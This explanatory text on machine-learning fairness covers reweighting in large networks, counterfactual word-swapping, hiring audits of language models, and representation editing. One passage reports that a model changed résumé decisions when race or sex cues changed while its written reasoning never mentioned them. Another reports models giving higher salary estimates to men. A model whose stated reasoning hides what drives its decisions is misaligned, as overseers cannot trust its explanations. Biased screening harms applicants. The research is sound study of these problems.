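In the loan table, people with the same recorded facts have different marks, so any rule must fail to match some of them. The weights determine which mismatches matter most. A neural network passes each record through layers of calculations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and may have more parameters than there are records. If the lender also supplies exact incomes, addresses and dates of birth, so that no two applicants have the same record, a large network can match every mark, including the wrong ones, which leaves no mismatches for the weights to trade off.

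### Why weights fade in a large network

Suppose the records form two equally large clusters on a credit score, with every good risk at 6 and every bad risk at 4. Training has to set the position of the boundary, c, and how quickly confidence grows with distance from it, k. One common measure gives each person an error of e^(−k × distance), where distance is negative on the wrong side of the boundary. If each good mark has a weight of w, the total error is smallest when

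c = 5 − ln(w) ÷ (2k)

| Confidence (k) | Boundary with a weight of 1 | Weight of 3.5 | Weight of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.37 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.94 | 4.72 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.99 | 4.97 |

Because the clusters don't overlap, increasing k always lowers the total error, so training keeps increasing k. With a weight of 3.5, the boundary is at 4.37 when k is 1, and the lender would approve a new applicant who scores 4.9. When k reaches 10, the boundary is at 4.94, and the lender would reject the same applicant. With enough training, the boundary ends up midway between the clusters, whatever the weight. If the clusters overlapped, a very large k would make the errors for points on the wrong side of the boundary enormous, so k would stop growing and the weight would still affect the boundary.

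Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that class weights had a large effect early in training and almost none after many passes through the data. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, and trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, with weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed that a large network can still make many errors on a small group after reweighting. The networks classified celebrities' hair as blonde or not, using photographs in which few of the blonde people were men. Each combination of sex and hair colour had the same total weight. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group on which it did worst. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph had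 a lower average error but misclassified more than 60% of blonde men, the group on which they did worst. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can use signs of sex as a shortcut to hair colour and memorise the few blonde men as exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new photographs of blonde men.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later proved that when a straight boundary can separate the data, weights affect how fast training approaches the final boundary but not where it lies. Training approaches that boundary very slowly, which helps explain why weights can still matter in practice. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training and to very wide networks. ("ERM" is ordinary, unweighted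 training.) In the simplest case, each step of training moves the parameters by some combination of the training records. If there are more parameters than records, only one such combination fits every record, so weighted and unweighted training end at the same parameters. The proof assumes unlimited training time, so it doesn't rule out a benefit when training stops earlier.

### Ways to keep the weights working

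Two remedies stop k from growing too large. The first, L2 regularisation, adds a penalty for large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They thought it odd that a weight's effect should depend on an apparently unrelated setting. Zhai and colleagues proved that the penalty doesn't help unless it is large enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse. This may be why *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that L2 penalties, tuned in the usual way, changed fairness measures by less than 0.5% in most cases. In Sagawa and colleagues' large networks, stronger penalties helped the worst-served group but raised the average error.

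The second remedy is to stop training early, while the example weights still affect what the network learns. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) gives a simplified model of a large network that reproduces this early effect. But the developer needs some reliable test data from the small group to choose a good stopping point.

Training on a balanced subset avoids the problem by removing records instead of weighting them. In the loan table, the rarest records are the 120 good risks from Group B. Keeping 120 of each of the four kinds of record leaves 480 of the 1,000, and half of each group are then good risks. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large network trained on a balanced subset with less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it. The result is encouraging for fairness, but the method discards most of the data that make large networks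 accurate on average.

In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) instead multiply the network's score by a number that depends on group. In the cluster example, halving the score for good risks moves the final boundary from 5 to 4.67, and it stays there however large k becomes. On an image dataset with one image in the rare classes for every 100 in the common ones, the method raised accuracy on the worst-served class from 21.5% to 57.2%. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) prove for a simplified setting that larger adjustments of this kind help the worst-served group but lower average accuracy.

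Last-layer retraining takes less computation. The developer trains the network normally, then replaces only its final layer with one fitted to records held back from the original training. Some researchers had reported gains even when those records were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), using two photograph datasets and two text datasets and varying the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones. Retraining clearly helped the worst-served group only when the held-back records were better balanced than the original training data. Earlier methods that seemed to work without group labels had mostly improved the balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to records on which the network did poorly.

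A final layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit every record and weights work again. But the usual weight may be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculate the weight that equalises the error rates of a rare and a common class:

weight = r + (r − 1) × δ ÷ (2p − δ)

Here p is the rare class's share of the records, r is the size of the common class divided by the size of the rare class, and δ is the number of parameters divided by the number of records. If the rare class is 20% of the data, r is 4, which is the usual weight. With one parameter for every five records, the formula gives a weight of 7. With two or more parameters for every five records, no weight equalises the error rates. The formula assumes artificial data and squared error, but experiments with photographs also needed larger weights when there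 were fewer records.

These experiments concern small groups and misleading shortcuts. They treat the labels as correct, so they don't show that a weight of 3.5 would correct prejudiced marks, even when combined with one of the remedies. A network that matches every record has also learned the 120 wrong marks.

### The three sources of bias in text

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in a very large collection of text. Its developer can't calculate Reweighing's weights as a lender can, because the text isn't labeled by group or outcome. Historical prejudice, selection and feature definition are still sources of bias, but they are harder to separate.

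Historical prejudice enters training data through what people have written. If most sentences about nurses use "she", the model learns to predict "she", whether the writers were stereotyping or accurately describing a hospital where most nurses were women. Selection bias arises because some languages and communities supply little of the text. A model may then interpret their speech less accurately or respond to it differently. *Qistas* (2026) sets out a test of the unconfirmed hypothesis that models refuse requests in Iraqi Arabic more often than the same requests in standard Arabic. A person's way of writing can also reveal their group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence that models make racist decisions based on dialect alone.

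Feature-definition bias can arise when developers decide which text is good. They filter out pages that seem low-quality, and later train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. The filter's scores and the raters' preferences are proxies for quality. A filter that favours encyclopaedic writing could discard a sensible discussion in dialect, and raters could prefer a fluent answer to a more accurate one. Collecting more text from speakers of the dialect won't help if the filter discards that too.

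A developer who trains a language model for one narrow task has labels and can use them to rebalance the data. One of Hill and colleagues' text datasets contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and mentions of race, religion or gender are correlated with the label. Retraining only BERT's last layer on better-balanced comments helped the worst-served group about as much as training the whole model on comments with the same balance. BERT is small and old by current standards, and a model that writes free text has no simple set of labels to balance.

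### Swapping the words for a group

Counterfactual data augmentation is a simple causal method for text. The developer copies each sentence that mentions a group, swaps the group words in the copy, and trains the model on both versions. For example, *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes a scheme with 124 pairs of gendered words, which adds "the man cleaned the kitchen" to data containing "the woman cleaned the kitchen". Together, the two sentences link kitchens equally to women and men. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced the method and states its main assumption, that an unbiased model should produce the same outcome for both versions of a sentence.

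If each record in the loan table were a letter that stated the applicant's group, swapping would give the following training data.

| | Original letters | Swapped copies | Good risks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600, with 360 good risks | 400, with 120 good risks | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |
| Group B | 400, with 120 good risks | 600, with 360 good risks | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

As with Reweighing, both groups end up at 48% whatever the table's history. If the officers were prejudiced, the copies spread their 120 wrong marks more evenly across letters from both groups but don't correct them.

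Swapping is weaker than Reweighing in one respect. Each copy keeps the rest of the letter, including the address, so 56% of the letters from the north of the city and 35% of those from the south still have good marks, and the network can go on using address in place of group. In causal terms, swapping removes only the direct effect of the group words. It assumes that everything else in the text, including what the applicant earned and where they lived, would have been the same if they had belonged to the other group.

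That assumption also produces false or senseless text. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about hot flashes and menopause in which "she" becomes "he". A simple swap can turn Queen Elizabeth into a king, and "her" may need to become "his" or "him". In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) point out that word lists miss terms nobody thought to include, and they train a model to write the copies instead. Languages that mark gender on many words are harder still, according to *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020), because one swap requires changes elsewhere in the sentence.

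Such mistakes may be fairly rare in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of the 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%), mostly pronouns that no longer matched a name. A few mismatched pronouns probably do little harm, but a medical model trained on swapped symptoms could give dangerous advice.

There is less evidence that swapping makes decisions fairer. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, Karri and Mallireddy (2025) trained a classifier on short English sentences about people's jobs.

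| Training data | Accuracy | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 96.7% | 7.2% |
| With simple swaps | 95.6% | 0.7% |
| With copies written by a language model | 99.1% | 1.9% |

The sentences were so simple that the original classifier was already almost always right, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would work on long and varied documents. A more basic difficulty is that few organisations can retrain a leading language model, and most must try to correct its behaviour when they use it. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* shows that a naive version of counterfactual augmentation, applied at that stage, fails to meet fairness requirements for individuals.

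### Audits of models that screen job applicants

Most audits of language models borrow the design of Kline and colleagues' experiment and send the model applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's group. Gao and colleagues' audit, which found that bias had disappeared or reversed after 2023, used 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs and asked each model only for "yes" or "no". The 2023 model, GPT-3.5, approved applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Among later models, the largest gap was 3.01 points in favour of Black names, and an OpenAI model from March 2026 showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later rounds of training caused the reversal,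 but they couldn't test this because they compared only finished models.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models received 40,726 requests to rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons met the study's significance standard, which was made stricter because some differences among so many comparisons would look significant by chance. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, and the gap in acceptance was 0.2 percentage points. The effect of being listed first was about as large as any group difference, or larger.

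This is good evidence that names don't have large effects on these models when the prompt is simple. In hiring, the researchers could also rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the biggest one in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they couldn't in lending or triage. Agents, which take actions instead of only giving answers, may behave somewhat differently. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four of 34 reported results still held after a similar correction.

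Names may also be too weak a signal of race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to guess users' race from various clues. One model, OLMo-2, guessed that almost every user was white unless the prompt said otherwise. A model that doesn't associate names with race will pass an audit based on names but could still discriminate when race is stated.

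Results differ when job applications contain more detail. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés. Each résumé's versions had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version. The average estimate was higher for men in every combination of model and instructions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

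To find out why, the researchers used four of the models and 300 résumés, varying the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Words associated with men raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and instructions. The name, title and pronouns had a clear effect in only four combinations, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. Much of the gap therefore came from how the résumés described people. Whether that is unfair depends on the causal path. An employer might want a decisive manager, but "decisive" is a poor guide if referees use the word more readily for men.

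The wording of a job advertisement can change which group a model favours. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language led models to favour non-white applicants, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged them. A model can also appear fair when tested on names and still favour people who are already privileged. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anglo, Latino or Arabic names had no significant effect on scores, but institutional prestige and country gave significant advantages.

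The clearest test of realistic prompts is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave each model one of four instructions not to discriminate, which kept bias close to zero in simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the diversity-related phrases from one company's description made little difference.

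Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signs of race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. Hiding names did not remove the bias, because models could infer race from membership of a college's alumni network. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a finding that nine models could recover identity from résumés with the identifying details removed.

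With detailed prompts, models have still produced higher salary estimates for men and higher interview rates for Black and female candidates. Both results come from models that newer ones have largely superseded. Vohra and Ravikiran tested more recent models, but with minimal prompts, so their results don't show whether adding a company description and a strict quota would bring the gaps back.

### Editing what the model represents

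Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the model. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, and information about race or sex often lies along a particular direction in them. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model many invented cases that differ in race or sex, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, with some rescaling, to find the direction that separates the groups.
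3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model reads an application, move its numbers to that midpoint and leave everything else unchanged.

If v is the list of numbers, u the direction and b the midpoint, the edited list is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If applications with white names average 3 along the direction for race and those with Black names average 1, the method sets every application's value along that direction to 2.

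The researchers tested this on four models whose internal numbers they could change. The gaps in realistic prompts fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. The edit also worked when a college was the only clue to race, although the researchers had found the direction using other clues. On a general knowledge test, three models lost between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points and the fourth lost 3.7.

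This is stronger evidence than any of the swapped-text tests, because the edit worked on real résumés not used to design it. It may not work as well in other models. Karvonen and Marks note that an earlier attempt on two small models only halved the bias and generalised poorly to new prompts. Their own test covered two races and two sexes. A company that rents a model over the internet also usually can't edit its internal numbers. *Fairness Pruning* studies models of up to 3 billion parameters, but so far it mainly locates the individual neurons that react to group.

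Even a perfect edit would have roughly the same effect as deleting the group column from data in which no other feature reveals group. It could stop a model from treating equally qualified applicants differently, but it would not restore experience that an applicant missed because of past discrimination. It could also do harm where a feature is measured differently across groups, as in the simulated admissions with understated test scores, because the model would lack the group information needed to correct the scores.
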